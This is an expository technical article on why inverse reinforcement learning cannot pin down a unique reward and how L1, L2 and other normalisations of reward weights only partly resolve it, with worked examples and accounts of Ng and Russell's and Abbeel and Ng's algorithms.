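# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and the normalisation of reward weights

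## Inverse reinforcement learning and why its answer is not unique

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a driver, an animal, or a piece of software. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function (a numerical score for each situation) and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, an observer has to infer the reward function from the behaviour.

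Researchers took up the problem partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A competent driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, but probably could not state the weight of each. Inferring the weights from the person's driving looks easier. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

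Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell (2000) acknowledged when they formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A common remedy is normalisation, a rule that picks one reward from among those that fit the data equally well. Usually the rule fixes the size of the reward, for instance by requiring the absolute values of its weights to sum to one. Most of the ambiguity has nothing to do with size, so fixing the size does not resolve it.

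### Policies, linear rewards and feature expectations

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows π passes through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and its discounted return is

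R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the starting state, the chance in the transitions and any randomness in the policy itself. An optimal policy has the highest value available.

Much of the work on normalisation assumes that the reward is linear:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

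Here φ(s) lists k features of the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car, and w is the vector of reward weights. The observer knows the features and wants the weights. Linearity makes the value of a policy very simple:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗR(s_t)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γᵗφ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The second step substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the sum and the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every step. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature. In practice, an observer estimates the agent's feature expectations by averaging each feature's discounted total over recorded runs.

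Policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every w. Geometrically, each policy is a point in k-dimensional space, and the optimal policy is the point furthest in the direction of w.

### An example with three routes

Suppose a walker can cross a town by three routes, each with two features. The first feature counts stretches of parkland and the second counts stretches of shopping street, with any discounting already applied.

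| Route | Park | Shops | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3w₁ + w₂ |
| B | 1 | 2 | w₁ + 2w₂ |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The walker takes A. If the walker is maximising reward, A must be at least as good as B, which gives 2w₁ ≥ w₂, and at least as good as C, which gives 3w₁ ≥ −w₂. Any pair of weights that satisfies both inequalities explains the choice. With w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical, these pairs fill a wedge that starts at the origin and opens to the right, between the rays through (1, 2) and (1, −3). The wedge is a cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple of each of its points.

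Adding the inequalities gives 5w₁ ≥ 0, so the observer can conclude that the walker likes parks, unless both weights are zero. The observer can't tell whether the walker likes shops, because Route A is the best choice with weights of either (1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, −1/2). The walker enjoys shops as much as parks in the first case, but in the second dislikes them just as strongly and puts up with one stretch of shops to get three stretches of park.

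### Where the ambiguity comes from

Positive scaling is the simplest source of non-uniqueness. For any c > 0, (cw)·μ(π) = c(w·μ(π)), so multiplying the weights by c multiplies every policy's value by c without changing their order. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. Setting c = 0 gives the degenerate all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. This reward satisfies the inequalities in every IRL problem of this kind, whatever the agent does.

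Adding a constant k to the reward in every state adds k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, which again leaves their order unchanged. Amin and Singh prove that R and cR + k have the same optimal policies whatever the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so no experiment that varies these could distinguish the two rewards. Whether changing the weights can add a constant to every reward depends on the features. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block to mark whether the agent is inside it. The agent is always in exactly one block, so adding k to all 64 weights adds k to every reward. Changing the walker's two weights cannot add a constant to every reward, because both features are zero all along route C.

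A much larger family of changes comes from potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, without changing which policies are optimal. Φ works rather like height on a hill: the agent collects a payment for climbing and pays it back on the way down. Over a whole run the additions are

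[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and the leftover γⁿΦ(s_n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not influence. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, so the full ranking of policies, including which one is optimal, stays the same.

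Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or a positive linear transformation may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on that paper, gives the example of a cyclist who receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the cyclist does better by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. Under shaping, the step back would lose the bonus of 3, and the two steps would earn −2, as they did originally. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learning agent was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away, and rode in circles of 20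 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of shaping as long as episodes never end. If Φ(s) = −k/(1 − γ) in every state, then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) equals k. For episodes that can end, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be zero in terminal states. The last transition then receives k/(1 − γ) instead of k, which makes up for the later rewards the agent forgoes by finishing. Without this larger final reward, adding a constant can change behaviour. For example, an agent that doesn't discount prefers a two-step errand with a total reward of 4 to a five-step errand with a total of 3. Adding 1 per step raises the totals to 6 and 8, so the agent switches to the longer errand. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel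 modelling, treats constant shifts as harmless only where the modeller fixes or otherwise controls the length of an episode.

A linear reward on states, w·φ(s), excludes most shaped rewards, because the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) generally depends on the next state s′ and w·φ(s) does not. This reduces the ambiguity, but only because the modeller chose this form for the reward, and the agent's behaviour provides no evidence for that choice.

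The wedge in the walker's example comes mostly from slack in the inequalities that define optimality. Under (1/2, 1/2) route A is worth 2 and route B is worth 3/2, so the weight on shops can change considerably in either direction before the walker would switch. The choice of A shows that A is at least as good as the alternatives, but not by how much. Ng and Russell wrote out the exact inequalities for a fully known policy. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, to distinguish it from the representational unidentifiability that comes from scaling and constants, and they show how to reduce it by watching the same agent in more environments. For example, if the walker can choose between one stretch of shops, (0, 1), and nothing, (0, 0), choosing the shops establishes that w₂ ≥ 0. If the observer can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions,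 a logarithmic number of such experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. Noise in the agent's choices can also remove slack, because the frequency of mistakes provides information about the margins. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that, for one standard model of noisy choice, the only remaining ambiguity is shaping.

Finally, a feature may never vary in the data. Suppose that all three routes cross the same bridge once. The feature expectations become (3, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The third weight adds w₃ to the total reward of every route, so it cancels in every comparison, and we cannot tell whether the walker likes or dislikes the bridge. Similarly, the reward in a state that the agent cannot reach can take any value. For states that an optimal agent could reach but never visits, Skalse and colleagues find that the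 reward can vary greatly, but it must not be high enough to make a detour worthwhile.

### Fixing the size of the weights

A norm is a measure of the size of a vector. Three of them matter here:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_k|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary length, ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + w_k²).
- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, ‖w‖∞ = max |w_i|.

The weight vector w = (1/4, −3/4) has an L1 norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 0.79, and an L∞ norm of 0.75. In two dimensions, the vectors of norm one form a diamond under L1, a circle under L2, and a square under L∞.

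Two constraints that use the L1 norm are easy to confuse. The unit L1 ball is the set of all w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the diamond with its interior. The unit L1 sphere is the set with ‖w‖₁ = 1, the outline alone. Only the ball contains zero. Abbeel and Ng use both constraints in the same paper. Their theory assumes that the true weights lie in the ball, which they say keeps rewards bounded. If the features are between 0 and 1 and the weights are in the ball, no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value. In the grid experiment, they draw sparse random weights and rescale them so that ‖w‖₁ = 1, which puts them on the sphere.

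Restricting w to the ball removes very little ambiguity. If the ball contains w, it also contains w/2, w/100 and zero, and all the positive multiples explain the same behaviour. Restricting w to the sphere removes the scaling ambiguity exactly, because each ray from the origin crosses the sphere once. This requires assuming that the agent cares about at least one of the listed features, which seems reasonable in most applications. Amin and Singh make a similar concession in their definition of successful identification. An agent with zero reward may do anything, including behave just like an agent with real preferences, so a method guaranteed to recognise the zero-reward agent would misidentify the agent with preferences.

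The sphere excludes the zero reward but not every degenerate reward. In the bridge version of the example, the weights (0, 0, 1) lie on the sphere and make all three routes equally good. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, a weight of 1/64 on each block also has L1 norm one and gives the same reward everywhere. The sphere also doesn't remove the ambiguity from added constants, since adding a constant k to all 64 weights and rescaling usually gives a different point on the sphere with the same optimal policies. Amin and Singh's normalisation handles both scale and added constants by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) and every constant reward becomes zero.

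Under any of these rules, more than one set of weights can still explain the walker's choice, as the original two-feature example shows. The edges of the wedge, w₂ = 2w₁ and w₂ = −3w₁, meet the L1 sphere at (1/3, 2/3) and (1/4, −3/4). The weights that explain the choice now form a path along the diamond from (1/4, −3/4) through the corner (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3). The path covers three quarters of one side and two thirds of the next, or 17/12 of a side out of four, which is 17/48 of the perimeter. Normalising has removed one dimension, reducing the wedge to a line, and has limited the weight on parks to between 1/4 and 1. The weight on shops can still be anywhere from −3/4 to 2/3, so its sign is still unknown.

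An algorithm that returns a single point on this path will still give the second weight a definite sign. That sign comes from the algorithm's rule for choosing a point, so a user would be wrong to read it as a finding about the walker.

### Acting well and learning what the agent values

Whether this non-uniqueness matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Ng and Russell named two uses, which were acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's true ones as long as they help the learner to imitate, but someone who wants to understand an agent's motives needs them to be right.

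Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether the data suffice for a given application. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward. The data suffice to determine g(R) if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. In their terms, the application then tolerates the ambiguity of the data.

For the walker, f(R) is the choice of route A. If g is the best route through the same town, the ambiguity is nearly harmless, since any weights strictly inside the wedge make A the unique best route. The exceptions are the edges, where A ties with another route, and zero, where all routes tie. Abbeel and Ng rely on a similar tolerance for ambiguity. They guarantee performance close to the expert's but say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

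The same data don't determine g if g is the sign of the walker's feeling about shops, or what to do when route A is closed. Route B is worth 3/2 and beats C under (1/2, 1/2), but it is worth −1/2 and loses to C under (1/2, −1/2). Skalse and Abate prove that, except when there is only one state and two actions, there are always two rewards with the same optimal policies that rank some of the remaining policies differently. The two aims therefore overlap, because a learner that has to act well after circumstances change needs to know some of what the agent values. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) finds that many early papers could ignore the ambiguity because their applications tolerated it, and that the problem surfaced when researchers tried to use a recovered reward in a new environment.

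## Ng and Russell's linear programme: bounded rewards and an L1 penalty

The walker had only three routes, so the observer could compare the chosen one with each of the others. An MDP with 25 states and four actions has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, ways to assign an action to each state, too many to compare one at a time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell replaced these comparisons with linear inequalities, one for each state and each action the agent does not take there, so this example needs only 75. Many rewards satisfy the inequalities, and Ng and Russell chose among them by bounding each state's reward and penalising the L1 norm of the reward vector.

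### When a known policy is optimal

Suppose that there are N states, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's action in every state. The reward R is then a column of N numbers. Ng and Russell relabel the actions so that the agent's choice is called a₁ in every state. Their condition uses these matrices:

- P_a has N rows and N columns. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j after action a. P_a₁ therefore describes how the agent actually moves.
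- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ converts rewards into values. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i.

The third matrix comes from the definition of value. Let V be the column vector of the policy's values, one for each starting state. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_a₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

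If the agent took some other action a once and then went back to its usual policy, it would get R + γP_aV. A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation of this kind does better from any state, which means R + γP_a₁V ≥ R + γP_aV in every row. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, points out in setting out the proof, R appears on both sides and drops out. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

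(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

For example, consider a corridor of three rooms. The agent can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Let γ = 1/2, and suppose that the agent always steps right. Then V₃ = 2R₃, V₂ = R₂ + R₃ and V₁ = R₁ + ½R₂ + ½R₃. Stepping right is optimal if

- in room 1, V₂ − V₁ = −R₁ + ½R₂ + ½R₃ ≥ 0
- in room 2, V₃ − V₁ = −R₁ − ½R₂ + (3/2)R₃ ≥ 0
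- in room 3, V₃ − V₂ = −R₂ + R₃ ≥ 0

The rewards (0, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, ½, 1) all pass. The middle room has the same reward as the first under (0, 0, 1) and a higher reward under the other two, and the observer cannot tell which of the three is right.

As in the walker's example, the solutions form a cone that contains R = 0. The cone is convex because the sum of two solutions is also a solution. It contains every constant reward because each row of P_a₁ and of P_a sums to one, so P_a₁ − P_a maps any constant vector to zero.

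An obvious repair is to require that the observed policy be the only optimal one, which replaces ≥ with a strict inequality. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, associates uniqueness with the ≥ version, but that version allows R = 0. The strict version excludes all constant rewards, including zero. However, as Vaidyanath notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. If (0, 0, 1) is a strict solution for the corridor, so is (0, 0, 0.000001).

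### The linear programme

Ng and Russell instead look for a reward that makes deviations costly. For each state they take the margin by which the agent's action beats the next best one, and add up these margins. They also prefer small rewards, which they regard as simpler, so they subtract a penalty. Fischer gives the full problem, which is to maximise

Σ_s min_{a ≠ a₁} [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

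subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (The true difference in action values has an extra factor of γ, which the formula omits. This only changes the units of λ.)

A standard reformulation replaces the minimum and the absolute values, which are non-linear, with new variables and linear constraints. For each state, it adds a variable t_s that must be no greater than the margin over each alternative action, and a variable u_s that must be at least R(s) and at least −R(s). Maximising Σt_s − λΣu_s then raises each t_s to the smallest margin and lowers each u_s to |R(s)|. The objective and constraints are now linear, so ordinary linear programming software can find the optimum.

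In the corridor there is only one alternative action, and the three margins add up to −2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃. One unit of positive reward in room 3 adds 3 to this total, and one unit of negative reward adds 2 in room 1 or 1 in room 2. The L1 penalty subtracts λ for each unit, so a nonzero reward in a room raises the objective only when λ is less than the amount a unit adds there. With R_max = 1, the programme returns the following rewards.

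| Penalty λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's behaviour is the same throughout. Whether it dislikes room 1 depends entirely on the analyst's choice of λ.

### Why the penalty does not fix the scale

Doubling R doubles every margin and ‖R‖₁, so the whole objective doubles. If some reward gives a positive objective, a larger multiple of it gives a higher one, limited only by R_max. If no reward gives a positive objective, the zero reward is optimal. The optimum is therefore either zero or a reward with at least one entry at R_max or −R_max, apart from ties at a single value of λ. Without the bound, the problem would have no maximum for any λ small enough to avoid the zero solution. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to IRL, explains that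 the bound is there to prevent arbitrarily large differences between actions.

In regression with an L1 penalty, the squared error is quadratic in the weights and the penalty is linear, so the two balance at a particular size of the weights. Both terms in Ng and Russell's objective scale in proportion to the reward, so adjusting λ cannot produce an intermediate size.

The reward switches to zero at a threshold that Ng and Russell call λ₀. They suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. For any nonzero R, the objective equals ‖R‖₁ × (total margin/‖R‖₁ − λ), so λ₀ is the largest total margin per unit of L1 norm that any solution achieves. In the corridor, λ₀ is 3, achieved by placing reward in room 3 alone.

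Suppose the analyst instead maximises the total margin subject to ‖R‖₁ = 1, with no penalty or R_max. The constraint fixes the scale of R. The largest achievable margin is λ₀, by the definition just given, and in the corridor the solution is (0, 0, 1). With λ just below λ₀, Ng and Russell's programme returns such a solution rescaled so that its largest entry is R_max. If R_max were 10, the penalised programme would return (0, 0, 10) in the corridor and the constrained one would still return (0, 0, 1). A reward spread evenly over ten states would have an L1 norm of 10R_max under the penalised programme and 1 under the constrained one.

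The penalty also fixes the additive constant in the reward, which the margins do not determine. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 0) differ by a constant and both have a total margin of 3. An agent with the first reward enjoys room 3, while one with the second finds the other two rooms unpleasant. The penalty is λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so the first always has the higher objective value. Among rewards that differ by a constant, the L1 norm is smallest when the median reward is zero. Using the penalty therefore assumes that the agent is indifferent to most states, which is often a sensible guess but is not supported by the agent's behaviour.

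### Larger problems and the experiments

For very large or infinite state spaces, Ng and Russell use a linear reward and check the optimality condition only at a finite sample of states. There may be no nonzero reward of this form that makes the observed policy exactly optimal, so they allow the inequalities to be violated but count negative margins double in the objective. They bound each weight by |w_i| ≤ 1 and drop the L1 penalty. Doubling the weights still doubles the objective, because it doubles every margin, whether positive or negative. The solution is therefore either zero or has at least one weight at 1 or −1, which gives it an L∞ norm of one.

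A third algorithm handles the more realistic case where the observer has only recorded runs of the expert. It starts with a random policy and chooses weights, under the same bound, that make the expert's estimated value exceed that policy's. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of rivals, and chooses new weights against the longer list. It repeats this until the analyst is satisfied with the reward. Brown University's lecture slides on IRL (2024) describe this version as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

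Ng and Russell tried the first algorithm on a five-by-five grid. Shaz-5 describes the set-up in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a software repository that reimplements the tests. The agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where the episode ends. It can move in four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only one square carries a reward. The original results, which The Gradient reproduces, show the recovered reward becoming simpler as λ rises. In the reimplementation, the reward recovered from a trained agent's policy closely approximated the true one. This is encouraging, but the L1 penalty favours rewards concentrated in a single square, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents with moderate rewards in many states.

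The second experiment used the mountain-car task, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 for each step until the car arrives. The algorithm had to express the reward as a function of position alone, using 26 bell-shaped features. Shaz-5 found that the result captured the structure of the true reward. Unlike the grid experiment, this one has a true reward that is nonzero almost everywhere and uses no L1 penalty to pull the estimated reward towards zero.

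Ng and Russell tested the sampled-run algorithm on a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves in noisy steps of 0.2 units within a unit square, and the reward is 1 inside a smaller square in one corner. Shaz-5 reports reasonable solutions here too.

### Fixing the total margin

Later researchers have excluded degenerate rewards more directly. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, treat problems where both states and actions are continuous. They work with a cost c that the agent minimises. Let u(x) be a candidate for the lowest expected future cost from state x. The excess cost of action a is then

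c(x, a) + γE[u(x′)] − u(x)

where x′ is the next state. The expert is optimal if and only if some suitable u makes the excess non-negative everywhere and zero on average over the states and actions that the expert visits. For a finite problem with one fixed action per state, this reduces to Ng and Russell's inequalities. The solutions again form a convex cone that contains zero and every constant cost.

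To exclude constant costs, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the excess cost, integrated over all states and actions, to equal one. If c is a constant C, then u = C/(1 − γ) and the excess is C + γC/(1 − γ) − C/(1 − γ) = 0 everywhere, so the integral cannot be one. However, the proof equates u with the true lowest cost only where the distribution of starting states has weight. If the agent can never reach some region, u can be set too low there, and the resulting excess can bring the integral up to one even for a constant cost. The requirement therefore excludes constant costs only if the agent can reach the whole space from the starting states.

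Ng and Russell maximise the total margin, whereas this rule fixes a similar total. In the corridor, stepping right has no excess cost and stepping left has an excess cost of half the margin, so the equivalent rule is ½(−2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃) = 1. This fixes the scale and excludes constant rewards. But (0, 0, ⅔) and (−⅔, −⅔, 0) both satisfy it, so the analyst can still add a constant to a reward that varies. The rule also allows potential shaping for the same reason, since a matching change in u leaves the excess cost unchanged.

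Kamoutsi and colleagues' practical algorithm also puts the coefficients of c and u in L1 balls. It minimises ε, the amount by which the optimality conditions fail. The algorithm still needs the integral to rule out c = 0 and u = 0, which lie in the balls and give ε = 0. If the algorithm reaches a positive ε, the expert's total cost under the recovered c is at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) above the minimum. This bound is 11ε when γ = 0.9.

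### Comparing the demonstrators with a poor policy

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far it falls short of optimal. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's shortfall is within its limit. Halving the reward halves every shortfall, so the limits are meaningful only if the reward's scale is fixed. Kim and colleagues therefore require the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to one. Such rewards form the non-negative part of the unit L1 sphere.

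As in Abbeel and Ng's grid, a constant reward still qualifies. Mixing it with another reward can also make the shortfalls very small, even when the scale is fixed. A mixture of 99 per cent constant reward and 1 per cent R has the same optimal policies as R, but every shortfall is a hundredth of the size. Rewards near the constant therefore pass almost any test, as rewards near zero do in Ng and Russell's problem.

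Kim and colleagues first require the reward to make actions that no demonstrator took strictly worse than optimal. They add another constraint using any available information about how much better one demonstrator is than another. From the rewards that remain, they choose one that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy. A constant reward gives a gap of zero, so any reward that favours the demonstrators over the baseline is chosen ahead of it. The analyst has to know or assume that the baseline is much worse by the demonstrators' own standards. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning. If there is no obvious baseline, Kim and colleagues suggest a policy that acts at random.

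They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, comparing it with maximum entropy IRL, which fits a model of noisy choice. In the harder case, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the mean shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. A constant reward would score zero, the best possible result, so the figures are informative only because the baseline comparison has already excluded it.

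Their language-model experiment avoids this problem. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the researchers measured how often the learned model scored a correct response above one with at most one error. Kim and colleagues' method averaged 70.2 per cent, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would score.

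## Learning to match an expert when the weights lie in a unit L1 ball

Ng and Russell's linear programme returns a single reward, so it needs a rule for choosing among the many that fit. A learner that only needs a policy can avoid this choice. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner whose feature expectations are close to the expert's does nearly as well as the expert under every weight vector in the unit L1 ball. The true weights, w*, are assumed to lie in this ball, so the learner does not need to identify them.

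### Why matching the features is enough

If the features lie between 0 and 1, the assumption ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1 keeps every reward between −1 and 1, because |R(s)| ≤ Σ |w_i|φ_i(s) ≤ Σ |w_i| ≤ 1. The value of any policy therefore lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ).

Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that the learner has a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε. For any w in the ball, the learner's value differs from the expert's by

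|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. The second uses ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. (Squaring |w₁| + … + |w_k| gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms that are never negative, so the L1 norm is at least as large as the L2 norm.)

Suppose the walker always takes route A, and a learner takes A nine times in ten and B otherwise. The learner's feature expectations are 0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 2) = (2.8, 1.1), a Euclidean distance of about 0.22 from the walker's (3, 1). The learner loses 0.05 if the true weights are (1/2, 1/2) and 0.15 if they are (1/2, −1/2), so its loss stays below 0.22 in both cases without it knowing whether the walker likes shops.

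Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, and the proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

### The max-margin algorithm

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng use a loop like that of Ng and Russell's third algorithm, with a different constraint on the weights and a definite stopping rule:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and put it on the list.
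2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, that maximise the margin t by which the expert beats the best policy on the list.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, for every weight vector w of length one or less, some policy on the list scores at most ε below the expert, but which policy does so depends on w. Abbeel and Ng therefore offer two ways to finish. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the algorithm can compute the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's, which will be within ε. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies for k features.

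Step 2 uses the L2 norm although the theory assumes an L1 bound. The guarantee still holds because the L2 ball contains the L1 ball. The L2 constraint requires a quadratic programme, whereas an L1 constraint would have allowed a linear one, as in Ng and Russell's method. The L2 constraint also makes step 2 equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points by the widest possible gap, so existing software can do it. However, the algorithm must then match the expert under many weights that the theory excludes. For example, with 64 features, a weight of 1/8 on each gives an L2 norm of 1 but an L1 norm of 8.

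The weights found in step 2 depend on the list as well as the expert, as the walker's example shows. Suppose the first policy is route B. The gap between A and B is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and the weights that maximise the margin point in the same direction, at about (0.89, −0.45). Under these weights A is the best route, so the algorithm adds A to the list and stops because the margin is now zero. If the first policy is route C, the gap is (3, 1), the weights are about (0.95, 0.32), and the algorithm again finds A. The two runs differ only in their arbitrary starting policy, and both reproduce the walker's behaviour perfectly, but the weights from the first imply that the walker dislikes shops and those from the second imply that the walker likes them.

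Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their guarantee does not depend on recovering the true reward. Learning to act well and learning the reward can require different data. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can ask for demonstrations in states of its choice. Once the learner knows that one action is better than another in some state, it can act well there and needs no more demonstrations, but a learner trying to identify the reward might still want to find out how much better that action is.

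### The two theorems and the experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem is that the algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The proof is easiest to picture for a simpler version, the projection method, which replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a formula. It keeps track of a single point, the feature expectations of the best mixture it has built so far, and sets w to the difference between μ_E and this point. The next policy is optimal for w, so it lies at least as far in the direction of w as the expert does. The line from the current point to the new policy therefore passes closer to the expert than the current point, and the method moves to the closest point on it. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most √(k/(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)) until the distance falls below ε.

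The second theorem deals with the fact that the learner has to estimate μ_E from recorded runs. To get within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w* in the L1 ball, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

runs. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100. A guarantee of losing at most 10, with 95 per cent confidence, then takes about 100,000 runs. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

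Abbeel and Ng found that far fewer runs were enough in practice. Their grid is 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16. As in Ng and Russell's grid, 30 per cent of moves are random. The agent starts in a random square, and γ is 0.99. Each block has a 90 per cent chance of a zero weight and otherwise gets a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng discarded any draw with fewer than two nonzero weights before rescaling.

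Given the exact μ_E, the max-margin and projection methods converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly faster. In a second test, the algorithm estimated μ_E from sampled expert runs and came close to the expert's performance with only a few. It needed even fewer when given the blocks that had nonzero rewards. One rival method copied the expert's action in squares the expert had visited in the sampled runs and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for each block, either the expert's mix of actions or its most common action. All three needed many more runs, and the last two never reached the expert's level because one rule per block is too crude. The comparison slightly favours Abbeel and Ng's algorithm because they scored it by the best policy on its list, which a user would have to pick out by inspection.

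Some ambiguity in the weights does not affect this kind of guarantee. In the grid, the agent is always in exactly one block, so every policy's feature expectations add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the differences between two policies' feature expectations add up to zero. Adding a constant to all 64 weights therefore leaves the learner's loss unchanged, even if it takes the weights outside the ball.

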